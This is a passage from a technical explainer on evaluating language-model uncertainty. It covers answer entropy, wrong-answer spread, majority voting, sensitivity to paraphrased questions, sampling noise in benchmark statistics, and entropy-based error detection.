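The original entropy is 0.20 nats, the same as for the stuck question. The paper doesn't report how the wrong half of the new samples was divided, but the identity gives the possible range. If the wrong samples all gave the same option, $W = 0$ and the entropy is $h(0.5) \approx 0.69$. If they were spread evenly over B, C and D, $W = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and the entropy is $0.69 + 0.5 \times 1.10 \approx 1.24$. So entropy rose by between 0.49 and 1.04 nats while the solve rate rose tenfold, and the arrow points up and to the right, away from the ideal corner.

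The entropy would have risen however the wrong answers were divided. When 5% of samples are right and 95% give the same wrong answer, any improvement that leaves accuracy between 5% and 95% must increase the entropy. Correcting a confident mistake moves samples from the wrong answer to the right one, and a partial correction leaves them more evenly split between right and wrong.

Entropy would therefore be a bad way to choose between wordings when there is no answer key. Choosing the lower-entropy version of the cyclic-group question, for example, would mean choosing the one the model answers wrongly 95% of the time. Whether lower entropy usually goes with a more probable correct answer is an empirical question, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) investigates for reasoning traces.

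Another of the study's examples asks for the angle at each vertex of a star drawn on a clock face. The solve rate again rose from 5% to 50%, but the leading wrong answer, 150 degrees, made up only 40% of the original samples. The original entropy must have been between about 1.2 and 2.5 nats, and the new entropy between about 0.7 and 2.2, so entropy could have risen or fallen. The solve rates alone can't distinguish this question from the cyclic-group one, but the leading wrong answer's share of the original samples can, since it was 95% for the cyclic-group question.

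### How many answers the question allows

On a true-or-false question there is only one wrong answer, so $W$ is always zero and $H = h(p)$. Every dot lies on a single curve, and entropy gives no information beyond the solve rate. A model with a solve rate of 10% must have put 90% of its samples on the one wrong option, so an uncertain guess can't appear at a low solve rate. Entropy is highest, at 0.69 nats, when the model answers as if tossing a coin and its solve rate is 50%. That point is halfway up the map, so no dot can fall in the bottom right corner.

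With three options, $W$ can reach $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and with four it can reach 1.10. With four options and a solve rate of 5%, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.20 nats, when all the errors agree, to 1.24, when they are evenly divided. This range is wide enough to tell the two kinds of failure apart, though much narrower than on GSM8K, where the entropy of 40 samples at the same solve rate could reach 3.65.

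A pure guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it appears a quarter of the way up the map, at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. A dot at 5% with evenly divided errors needs a different explanation, because guessing would produce two or fewer correct answers in 40 for only about one question in a thousand. Something about the wording or the options must be steering the model away from the right answer, though not towards any particular wrong one.

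The number of options $M$ also determines when the spread of wrong answers can affect a vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, given enough samples, the vote is right if the correct answer is the single most probable one and wrong if some other answer is more probable. If the solve rate $p$ is above 50%, no wrong answer can be more probable than the correct one. If $p$ is below $1/M$, the correct answer can't win, because the $M-1$ wrong answers have an average share of $(1-p)/(M-1)$, which is then larger than $p$. The outcome depends on how the errors are spread only when $p$ is between $1/M$ and 50%.

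With four options, that range is 25% to 50%. With two options, there is no such range, and the solve rate alone determines the result of the vote. With free-form answers, the lower end of the range falls to nearly zero.

### Reporting the wrong answers separately

A simple remedy is to report the solve rate with the wrong-answer spread instead of the answer entropy. Anyone who has both coordinates of a dot on the original map can convert them:

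$$W = \frac{H - h(p)}{1-p}$$

No information is lost, except at a solve rate of 100%, where there are no wrong answers and $W$ is undefined. At every lower solve rate, $W$ has the same limits, 0 and $\ln(M-1)$, so the triangle becomes a rectangle and a change in solve rate no longer moves the dot sideways by itself. If the solve rate falls from 90% to 10% but the model's errors are all still the same wrong answer, $W$ stays at zero because the mix of errors has not changed.

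$W$ is still an imperfect predictor of whether voting picks the right answer. Suppose 12 of 40 samples are right. If 14 of the 28 wrong samples agree and the other 14 all differ, $W$ is 2.01 nats and the wrong answer wins the vote by 14 to 12. If the 28 wrong samples consist of seven answers given four times each, $W$ is slightly lower, at 1.95, but the right answer wins by 12 to 4. In the first case, the 14 one-off answers raise $W$ but leave the leading wrong answer with enough votes to win.

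The largest wrong answer's share of all samples, $L$, avoids this problem. The vote is right when $p$ is larger than $L$ and wrong when $L$ is larger. An overconfident error has a small $p$ and an $L$ near 1, while both are small for an uncertain guess. In the example above, $L$ is 35% when the vote fails and 10% when it succeeds.

The gap between $p$ and $L$ also governs how many samples a vote needs. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over $K$ independent samples returns the most probable answer with probability at least

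$$1 - (M-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. With four options and a gap of 20 percentage points, 200 samples guarantee a success rate of at least 94%. The bound is loose, and for 40 samples the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. It applies just as well when the most probable answer is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

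Dividing the count of the most common wrong answer by the number of wrong samples only can be more useful for describing the errors themselves. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinExam-10K* for multiple-choice questions from finance exams, giving each question once to 17 models. On 369 hard questions, the most common wrong option made up a median of 92% of the wrong answers. This measures whether different models make the same mistake, but the same calculation works for repeated samples from one model.

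That number has to be compared with chance, because wrong answers will cluster somewhat when there are few options. If 17 wrong answers fall at random on two wrong options, the more common one gets 60% of them on average, and with three wrong options the most common one gets 45%. Lin and colleagues calculated this chance level for each question and found a median of 60.5%, far below the 92% they observed. They also point out that exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes, so the agreement doesn't prove that the models share a flaw in their reasoning.

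The same baseline shows why both measures are unreliable when the model is rarely wrong. A single wrong sample always gives $W = 0$ and puts 100% of the errors on one answer, which looks like perfect agreement. With a solve rate of 90% and 40 samples, only four answers are wrong. If the model's errors were evenly divided among three wrong options, the true $W$ would be 1.10 nats, but estimates from four wrong answers would average only 0.78, because small samples make errors look more concentrated than they are. This problem is worst at high solve rates, where the kind of error matters least. At a solve rate of 10%, 36 of the 40 answers are wrong. Reporting the number of wrong samples beside $W$ lets readers judge how far to rely on it.

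Free answers make $W$ harder to estimate. If all 19 wrong answers to a question are different, the estimate is $\ln 19$ whether the model is choosing among 50 wrong answers or 50,000. This estimate is only a minimum, and more samples would usually raise it. $L$ is less affected, since rare answers barely change the share of a common one.

Unfinished runs can distort either measure. If ten runs break off without an answer, counting them all as one wrong answer called "none" makes them look like ten samples that agree, while counting each as a separate wrong answer makes them look like scatter. Unfinished runs are better reported separately from wrong answers. With free text, a grouping step that fails to merge two phrasings of one wrong answer will raise $W$ and lower $L$, which can make an overconfident error look like a guess.

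Even accurate values of $p$, $W$ and $L$ don't show which wrong answer the model gave. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented multiple-choice questions eight times with the options in different orders. The model got 1,079 questions wrong at least once and chose 1,676 different wrong options across them. If each question had a single tempting wrong option, there would have been only 1,079. A model can therefore consistently choose one wrong option in one order and a different wrong option in another. Both orders could have the same solve rate, spread and largest wrong share, so the arrow between them would have zero length.

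## Rewording experiments and how much of the change is real

A long arrow on the difficulty map doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to wording. Each end of the arrow is estimated from a limited number of samples, so some of its length may be sampling error, and the paraphrase may not ask quite the same question as the original.

### How far chance can move a solve rate

Suppose a question has the same true solve rate $p$ on two wordings, and we take $n$ samples of each. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of

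$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest when $p$ is 50%. With 40 samples of each wording it is at most 0.112, or about 11 percentage points.

A change of more than 25 points in the measured solve rate means at least 11 more or 11 fewer right answers out of 40. If the true solve rate stays at 50%, chance produces a rise that large about 1% of the time and a fall that large another 1%. At 90%, each happens less than once in 10,000. Zhou and colleagues saw changes of this size in about a quarter of paraphrases, so chance would account for less than a tenth of these changes even if every true solve rate were 50%.

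Nearly a quarter of paraphrases change the measured solve rate by more than 25 points, but some of those real changes are smaller and exceed 25 points only because of sampling error. If a paraphrase truly lowers the solve rate from 60% to 40%, the measured drop is more than 25 points about 28% of the time. Sampling error also makes some large changes look smaller, but small effects are usually more common than large ones, so the histogram probably shows too many large changes.

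Small changes in solve rate between two wordings are weak evidence of a real effect. Even if the true solve rate is 50% for both, two batches of 40 samples will differ by 10 points or more about 43% of the time. A 10-point change on a single question would need about 190 samples of each wording to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Entropy from small samples comes out too low

The horizontal axis of the map has an extra problem. Errors in the solve rate go up and down equally, but errors in entropy go mostly down. The measured share of each answer wobbles around its true value, and because the curve $-x \ln x$ bends downwards, wobbling lowers its average. To a first approximation, an answer with true share $p_a$ loses $(1-p_a)/2n$ from its term in the entropy. Over $M$ possible answers these losses add up to

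$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{M-1}{2n}$$

If a model picks evenly among four options, its true entropy is 1.39 nats. Estimates from 40 samples average 1.35 nats, which is close enough, but estimates from 5 samples average only 1.01.

This matters whenever the two ends of an arrow have different numbers of samples. If we sampled 40 answers to the original question and 5 to its paraphrase, the arrow for this model would point left by about 0.34 nats on average. The paraphrase would seem to have made the model more certain, even though it was guessing evenly both times. We can avoid this by using equal numbers, for example by repeatedly drawing 5 of the 40 original answers at random and averaging the entropies.

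Equal numbers don't remove the bias completely, because it grows as answers become more scattered, from zero when a model always gives the same answer to a large amount when it chooses among dozens. An arrow from a concentrated set of answers to a scattered one is therefore too short.

### Hard questions that improve on their own

Zhou and colleagues call a problem hard if its original solve rate is at most 50%, and they report accuracy on these problems separately. For GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, 31.3% of the problems were hard. Accuracy on them was 24.5% with plain voting and 39.4% with voting across eight naive paraphrases. This gain of about 15 points is much larger than the 3-point gain over all the problems.

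But some of the change would have appeared without any rewording. Suppose a problem's true solve rate is 55%. In about 32% of batches, 20 or fewer of the 40 samples will be right, and the problem will count as hard. If we then sample the same wording again, the measured solve rate will be above 50% about two times in three. Any group of problems selected for low scores includes some that scored low by chance, and their scores tend to rise on a second measurement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

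The reported figures show that the researchers used the same batch of samples to choose the hard problems and to measure the baseline. Using separate batches would have kept the selection from biasing the baseline. Every other problem had a solve rate above 50%, so plain voting must have been right on all of them. Accuracy of 24.5% on the hard problems and 100% on the others gives 76.4% overall, which matches the reported 76.3% apart from rounding. Accuracy on the easier problems could only fall from 100%, and with eight paraphrases it works out at about 97.5%.

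The hard problems added 4.7 points to overall accuracy, and the easier ones took away 1.7. Both changes are partly due to luck, and only a new batch of answers to the original wording would show how much. The overall gain isn't distorted in this way, because it covers every problem regardless of its first score.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, reworded only the questions that a model had got wrong. They matched each failed question to a grammatically similar one that the model had answered correctly, and had a model rewrite the failed question in the same sentence structure. They then added the questions answered correctly after rewording to the original score. On GSM8K, this added 57 correct answers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 88.9%.

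This procedure can't show a fall in accuracy, because the researchers never reworded the 1,115 questions that the model had already got right. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so random sampling didn't cause the changes in its answers. But if a model is nearly tied between two answers, almost any edit might change which one it gives, and rewording only the questions it got wrong means counting only the changes from wrong to right. The researchers manually checked ten pairs to see whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

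A milder form of the problem affects the 9.73-point gain that Han and colleagues report for Llama 3.1-8B on MATH-500. They gave the model paraphrases they already knew had led to right answers on the same question. When they used the same five types of paraphrase for every question, the gain was 8.4 points.

A simple control for all of this is to sample the original wording in two separate batches of 40 and draw an arrow from the first to the second. These arrows show how many large rises, large falls and changes in entropy occur without any rewording. Researchers can also use the first batch to select the hard problems and the second to set their baseline. The control requires one extra batch per question, and Zhou and colleagues don't report such a control.

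### Variance of Variations and its noise floor

Zhou and colleagues also propose a single number for a model's sensitivity to wording, called Variance of Variations. For each problem $q$, they take the solve rates $X(q)$ of the original and eight paraphrases, compute the variance of these nine numbers, and average it over the dataset:

$$\text{VOV} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}(X(q))\big]$$

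The researchers report the results as standard deviations. GPT-4 had both the lowest, 9.7 points on GSM8K, and the highest, 21.3 points on the maths questions in MMLU. For GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, the standard deviation was 20.6 points with naive paraphrases and 16.2 with guided ones. They call the values on the harder datasets unreasonably high.

These numbers would not be zero even if wording had no effect on the model. If the true solve rate is $p$ on all nine wordings, the nine estimates, each from $n$ samples, still vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table shows this noise floor in percentage points.

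| True solve rate on every wording | 5 samples per wording | 40 samples per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 17.9 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 9.7 | 3.4 |

The paper doesn't state how many samples each wording received. The first experiment used 40 for each, but the voting runs with eight paraphrases used only 5, and reusing those runs would have been natural. This matters because with 5 samples, a model that solved every wording of every problem 95% of the time would score 9 or 10 points by chance alone, about the same as GPT-4 on GSM8K. The highest value in the paper would be no larger than what chance alone would produce on problems with a solve rate of 50%.

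With 40 samples, most of the variation would be real. Sampling noise would be at most 7.9 points, and variances subtract, so GPT-3.5-turbo's 20.6 points would include at least $\sqrt{20.6^2 - 7.9^2} \approx 19.0$ points of real variation between wordings. Anyone who reports this measure should give the number of samples and subtract the noise. If $\hat p$ is the solve rate measured from $n$ samples of one wording, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of its sampling variance.

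### Questions, wordings and samples

Variance of Variations describes how much wording matters, but not how much it matters compared with the difficulty of the questions. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, separate the two. Let $R$ be 1 if a model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\theta$ be its accuracy over all the paraphrases of one problem. The total variance then splits into a part within problems and a part between them:

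$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time has a total variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If it gets every paraphrase of 80% of the problems right and every paraphrase of the others wrong, all the variance is between problems. If it instead gets 80% of the paraphrases of every problem right, all the variance is within problems, and every error depends on the phrasing. An ordinary benchmark has one wording per question, so the model would get the same score in both cases.

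Srikanth and colleagues summarise this with the chance that two paraphrases of a problem are both right or both wrong, which equals $1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$. In the example, this chance is 100% for the first model and 68% for the second.

The test used 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems with 7,782 paraphrases, all written by people and checked by one of the researchers. In one task, the model reads a situation and a conclusion and decides whether a new sentence makes the conclusion more or less likely. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that the researchers had trained for the task, was right on 84.6% of paraphrases and gave two paraphrases of the same problem the same answer 90.1% of the time. From these figures, about 38% of the variance in whether it was right came from wording. For a GPT-3 model the share was only about 24%, but its accuracy was 51.3% on a task with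 two options, which is close to chance. It often gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a problem whether or not that answer was right, so a low share of variance from wording doesn't by itself show that a model is reliable.

RoBERTa was also more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four sets of problems. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. Experiments that rely on machine-written paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much ordinary differences in users' wording would affect a model's answers.

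RoBERTa gives one fixed prediction for each text. A language model that samples its answers adds a further source of variation, because it can be right and then wrong on exactly the same wording. If $p_{qw}$ is the solve rate for wording $w$ of question $q$, and $\theta_q$ is now the average solve rate over that question's wordings, the variance has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}_q(\theta_q) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(p_{qw})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q,w}\big[p_{qw}(1-p_{qw})\big]$$

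Variance of Variations tries to measure the middle term, and the last term comes only from sampling. You can separate the two with 40 sampled answers per wording, but not with one.

### Paraphrases that change the question

More samples can't help if the paraphrase has a different correct answer from the original. Zhou and colleagues print about a dozen pairs of original and paraphrased questions, and in several pairs the two questions differ in meaning.

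One GSM8K problem reads: "Jenna has 4 roommates. Each month the electricity bill is \$100." It asks how much each roommate will pay per year if they divide the bill equally. The answer key gives \$240, which is the yearly total of \$1,200 divided among five people. GPT-3.5-turbo gave that answer in 15% of samples and answered \$300 in 80%, dividing the bill among only the four roommates. When the problem was paraphrased to say that Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", the share of correct answers rose to 95%.

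On the map, the original question is near the bottom left corner, with a low solve rate and an entropy of about 0.6 nats, so the usual rule would class it as an overconfident error. But "they" could easily mean the four roommates, in which case \$300 is right. Because the paraphrase removed this ambiguity, the improvement is weak evidence about whether the model is sensitive to rewording that preserves meaning. The model was arguably too sure of one reading, but that is a different fault from an arithmetic error, and the remedy is to ask what the user meant.

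In another pair, the original asks for the number of primes in the row of Pascal's triangle that begins 1, 6. The full row is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1, so the answer is zero, and the model found it in 70% of samples. The paraphrase gives 1 and 6 as the starting numbers but omits the word "row", asking for the number of primes in "the sequence of numbers in Pascal's Triangle". Every prime appears somewhere in the triangle, so a literal reader could answer that there are infinitely many. The solve rate fell to 10%, and no answer appeared in more than 25% of samples. The map shows this as an uncertain guess, but the uncertainty is reasonable because the paraphrased question no longer makes sense.

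The cupcake problem is a mixed case. Its paraphrase lost the detail that each person gets two cupcakes, and the solve rate fell from 80% to 25%. Accepting 27, the answer if each person gets one cupcake, would raise the paraphrase's solve rate only to 35%. But the paraphrase doesn't specify one cupcake each either, since it says only that everyone should have "an equal amount".

Other pairs still mean the same thing on a close reading. The paraphrase of the hat-pin problem keeps every quantity and relationship, yet the solve rate fell from 90% to 35%. A problem about two cyclists also kept its meaning, and its solve rate fell from 55% to 10%. One paraphrase of a problem on partial fractions changed little except a short instruction and the typesetting command for a fraction, and the solve rate rose from 20% to 65%. These changes are about four standard errors or more, so they are hard to attribute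 to chance, even allowing for the researchers' choice of striking examples.

Of the four printed drops in solve rate, two come from paraphrases that changed the question and two look genuine. That proportion shouldn't be applied to the whole histogram, but it shows that reading the paraphrases is as important as counting the answers. A good check is to have someone solve the paraphrase without seeing the original or the answer key. If they get a different answer, or can't tell what the question means, the pair should be removed from the map.

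### Which kinds of rewording matter

Han and colleagues sorted paraphrases into twelve types. Some change only the language, for example by reordering or merging sentences. Others replace the objects in the story, rename the variables, express the problem as a metaphor or break it into steps. The researchers tested Llama 3.1-8B on MATH-500 problems reworded with one type at a time, without showing it the originals, and reported accuracy for seven branches of maths. For some of the types, the table shows the average across the seven branches, with each branch weighted equally.

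| Version of the problem | Average accuracy over seven branches |
|---|---|
| Broken into steps | 28.3% |
| Original | 24.6% |
| Rewritten in a different style | 23.5% |
| Sentences reordered | 23.5% |
| Sentence structure changed | 22.8% |
| Objects replaced | 18.3% |
| Expressed as a metaphor | 12.3% |

The types of rewording that only rearrange the language lower the score by a point or two, which is no more than the variation between the three runs in many branches. The large effects come from types that change the task. Breaking a problem into steps provides part of a solution plan, and telling it as a metaphor means the model has to translate it back into maths. Large changes on individual problems could still cancel out in the averages, but a study that mixes all twelve types would mostly measure the effects of the most extreme ones.

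These paraphrases needed a lot of checking, even with instructions to keep the logic intact. A human reviewer and GPT-4.1-mini judged 200 of them and initially agreed on about 89% of judgements. After the researchers improved the instructions for judging, agreement on logical consistency rose to 94%. They regenerated failed paraphrases up to three times and rewrote by hand any that still failed.

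The best way to measure sensitivity to wording alone would be to use narrow types of rewording, such as a new sentence order or sentence structure, and to report each type separately.

### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the tests that checked their paraphrases carefully. It covers 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models range from Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

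GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following instructions such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase meant the same as the original, and a second, smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic verdict on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs, and agreement on the other two datasets fell between those figures.

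Each model answered each wording once, with deterministic decoding. Answers were labelled correct, incorrect or "not attempted" on the factual sets, and right or wrong on the maths sets. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the majority label across all the wordings. The researchers also counted the questions that received conflicting labels across wordings. GPT-4.1's results were as follows:

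| Benchmark | Accuracy on the original | Average over all wordings | Mismatch rate | Questions with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The last column may be too low. A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies that 26.5% of the GSM8K questions had conflicting labels, not 15.1%. The paper also gives two figures for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 got right on every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%. The lower figure fits the 26.5%, because GPT-4.1 got 96.5% of the questions right on at least one wording, and subtracting 70.0% from that leaves 26.5%.

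Across all 13 models, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on SimpleQA, 0.6 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH-500. The largest change for any model was 7.3 points. Mismatch rates reached 23%, and the share of questions with conflicting labels reached 47.6%. Results on many individual questions therefore changed, but these changes mostly canceled out in overall accuracy.

The most striking case is Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority verdict, yet the two verdicts differed on 23.1% of questions. According to the published flip rates, rewording changed the verdict from correct to not correct on 5.7% of questions and the other way on another 5.7%. On the remaining 11.7%, about half of the differences, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one, which doesn't affect accuracy.

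The flip rates also suggest that Williamson and colleagues might have found little net gain if they had reworded every question. On GSM8K, taking the majority verdict corrected 21.8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers but made 4.6% of its right answers wrong. If their Qwen model had also lost 4.6% of the 1,115 questions it got right, it would have lost 51, nearly cancelling the 57 recoveries.

### Why accuracy falls on average

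Sensitivity to wording explains why individual answers flip when questions are paraphrased, but not why average accuracy falls. If the original wording were no better than the paraphrases, rewording would help as often as it hurt. A fall in average accuracy therefore means that the original wording has some advantage.

Other studies also find that scores fall when questions are reworded. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Scores declined significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored 6 to 10 points lower on school science questions when they were paraphrased.

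Models may do better on the original wording because they saw it in training. Faghih and colleagues reply that models also answer many questions correctly only after they are paraphrased, so memorisation can't be the only cause. That is true of the individual switches between right and wrong answers, but memorisation could still cause the net fall in accuracy.

Faulty paraphrases are at least as good an explanation as weak understanding of language. Navarro Carranza had 7-billion-parameter models write the paraphrases and checked them automatically for length and novelty, but not for meaning. Checking by hand showed that some had added or dropped information. The paraphrases in the larger study are much better, but its GSM8K results still look suspicious. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, although their original accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.9%. If weak understanding of language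 were the main cause, the weak models should have lost much more than the strong ones. A shared set of bad paraphrases would lower every model's accuracy by a similar amount.

Paraphrases that changed the correct answer could explain all of GPT-4.1's 4.3-point drop on GSM8K. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic verdict on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they saw. If all of those paraphrases had a different answer from the original, they could lower GPT-4.1's score by about 7 points. This is an upper limit, because some of the disagreements were probably over nuances that didn't affect the answer.

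The researchers ran a stricter test, in which GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase. Agreement with the human reviewers rose to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. The weaker models' rates barely changed, going from 12.7% to 12.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. This seems right for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones, a third to a half of the apparent sensitivity disappeared along with the doubtful paraphrases. That drop amounts to only a dozen or so questions per model.

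### Reasoning mode and self-paraphrasing

Qwen 3 can write out its reasoning at length before it answers, and the researchers tested all six sizes with this mode on and off. They report that reasoning improves accuracy and consistency on average, but the effect varies by benchmark. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500, from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA. But on SimpleQA it rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, and it also rose for three of the other five sizes.

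SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and the 32-billion-parameter model knew only about 4% of them. Working through a maths problem can correct a misreading, but no amount of working can recover a fact that the model never learned. Reasoning may just give it more chances to talk itself into or out of attempting an answer. (The questions weren't identical with the mode on and off, because the researchers dropped answers on which their automatic graders disagreed, so small differences mean little.)

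On MATH-500, the same model with reasoning got all 141 original problems right, but its majority verdict across wordings was wrong on about three of them. With so few failures, the paraphrases of those problems are worth reading before deciding that the model is at fault.

Faghih and colleagues also asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, which the researchers present as an improvement, but for several models the main effect was that they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did better, with correct answers rising by 2.4 points and almost no increase in wrong ones.

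### Right or wrong against the answer itself

For the maths benchmarks, the paper gives the entropy across wordings in two forms. One counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, and the other treats every distinct numerical answer as its own category. The paper divides both by the logarithm of the number of wordings, so 1 means every wording gave a different answer.

| Model and benchmark | Right/wrong entropy | Answer-level entropy |
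|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH-500 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Llama 3 8B looks fairly stable on MATH-500 when answers are scored only as right or wrong, mainly because it gets about 73% of the wordings wrong. Many of those wrong answers differ from one wording to the next.

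The two columns are the total entropy $H$ and the right/wrong entropy $h(p)$ in the identity $H = h(p) + (1-p)W$, applied to wordings instead of repeated samples. The gap between them is $(1-p)W$. Dividing the average gap by the average error rate gives an average of the wrong-answer spread $W$ that gives more weight to questions with more errors. This average is $(0.56 - 0.10)/0.734 \approx 0.63$ for Llama 3 8B on MATH-500 and about 0.2 for GPT-4.1.

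GPT-4.1 may sometimes give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, but its low spread is weak evidence of this. It usually fails on only a few wordings of a question, and a single wrong answer always has a spread of zero. The downward bias in small samples would therefore pull its figure towards zero even if its errors were random.

### Why one answer per wording is not enough

Deterministic decoding removes sampling noise, which makes wordings easier to compare, but it also hides how sure the model was. Under greedy decoding, one model that would give an answer in 95% of samples and another that would give it in 30%, with the rest scattered, can both return that answer. Even if greedy decoding always returns the answer that would be most common among samples, a model that gets all eight wordings of a question wrong could have been sure or unsure of its answers.

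| Samples on each wording | Eight greedy answers | Kind of error on each wording |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on one wrong answer, the same for every wording | All the same | Overconfident |
| 30% on one wrong answer, the same for every wording, and the rest scattered | All the same | Uncertain |
| 95% on one wrong answer, different for every wording | All different | Overconfident |
| 30% on one wrong answer, different for every wording, and the rest scattered | All different | Uncertain |

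Agreement between the wordings shows whether they lead to the same mistake, which helps predict whether a vote across wordings will fail. It can't show whether the model was confident on any of them, because that requires repeated samples of each wording, as on the difficulty map.

The same gap weakens the claim that models have knowledge which the wrong phrasing hides. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 failed about a fifth of the original questions, but for 74.4% of those it answered at least one rewording of the question correctly. Faghih and colleagues reasonably take such cases as evidence of latent knowledge, because a correct free-form answer is very unlikely to be a blind guess. But a model that had a 16% chance of answering correctly on every wording, including the original, would get at least one of eight sampled answers right about 75% of the time. For such a model, eight more attempts at the original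 wording would work as well as eight paraphrases.

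## Error-detection tests of entropy and rewording

Entropy can be calculated without an answer key, so it can be used to detect errors if sampled answers tend to vary more when the model is wrong than when it is right. Rewording the question might improve detection by revealing answers that depend on the phrasing. A fair test compares one wording with several, using the same total number of samples.

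### Dividing the samples among paraphrases

Cox and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 answered each question six times in each version of the test. One version used the same wording all six times, and the others divided the six answers among two, three or six paraphrases. The researchers then tested how well they could use the spread of the answers to rank wrong responses as more doubtful than right ones.

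On TriviaQA, entropy had an AUROC of 0.743 with six samples of one wording and 0.782 with one sample of each of six wordings. The standard deviation over five repeats was about 0.01, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. Two wordings with three samples each reached 0.777, so most of the gain came from adding a second wording. Taking 12 samples of a single wording gave 0.774, so adding a second wording improved AUROC about as much as adding six samples.

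On Natural Questions, entropy was barely better than guessing, at 0.546 with one wording and 0.543 with six. This may be partly because plain entropy counts two phrasings of one answer as different answers. The researchers also tested semantic entropy and their own score, embedding variance. Embedding variance turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together, and measures how spread out the vectors are.

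| Score, with six samples in total | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.546 | 0.543 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.756 | 0.803 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Embedding variance | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.696 |

Rewording improved both of the scores that take meaning into account, on both datasets. But the choice of dataset mattered much more than the wording. Even in the best result on Natural Questions, a wrong answer looked more doubtful than a right one only about 70% of the time.

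Raising the temperature also improved the ranking, but it made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing the question improved the ranking without making the answers less accurate, and it helped more than adding irrelevant tokens to the question or changing the system message (the general instructions that come before the question).

### Variation within and between wordings

Pooling answers from several wordings adds entropy in a predictable way. Let $p_k$ be the distribution of answers to wording $k$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions over $K$ wordings. Then

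$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + B$$

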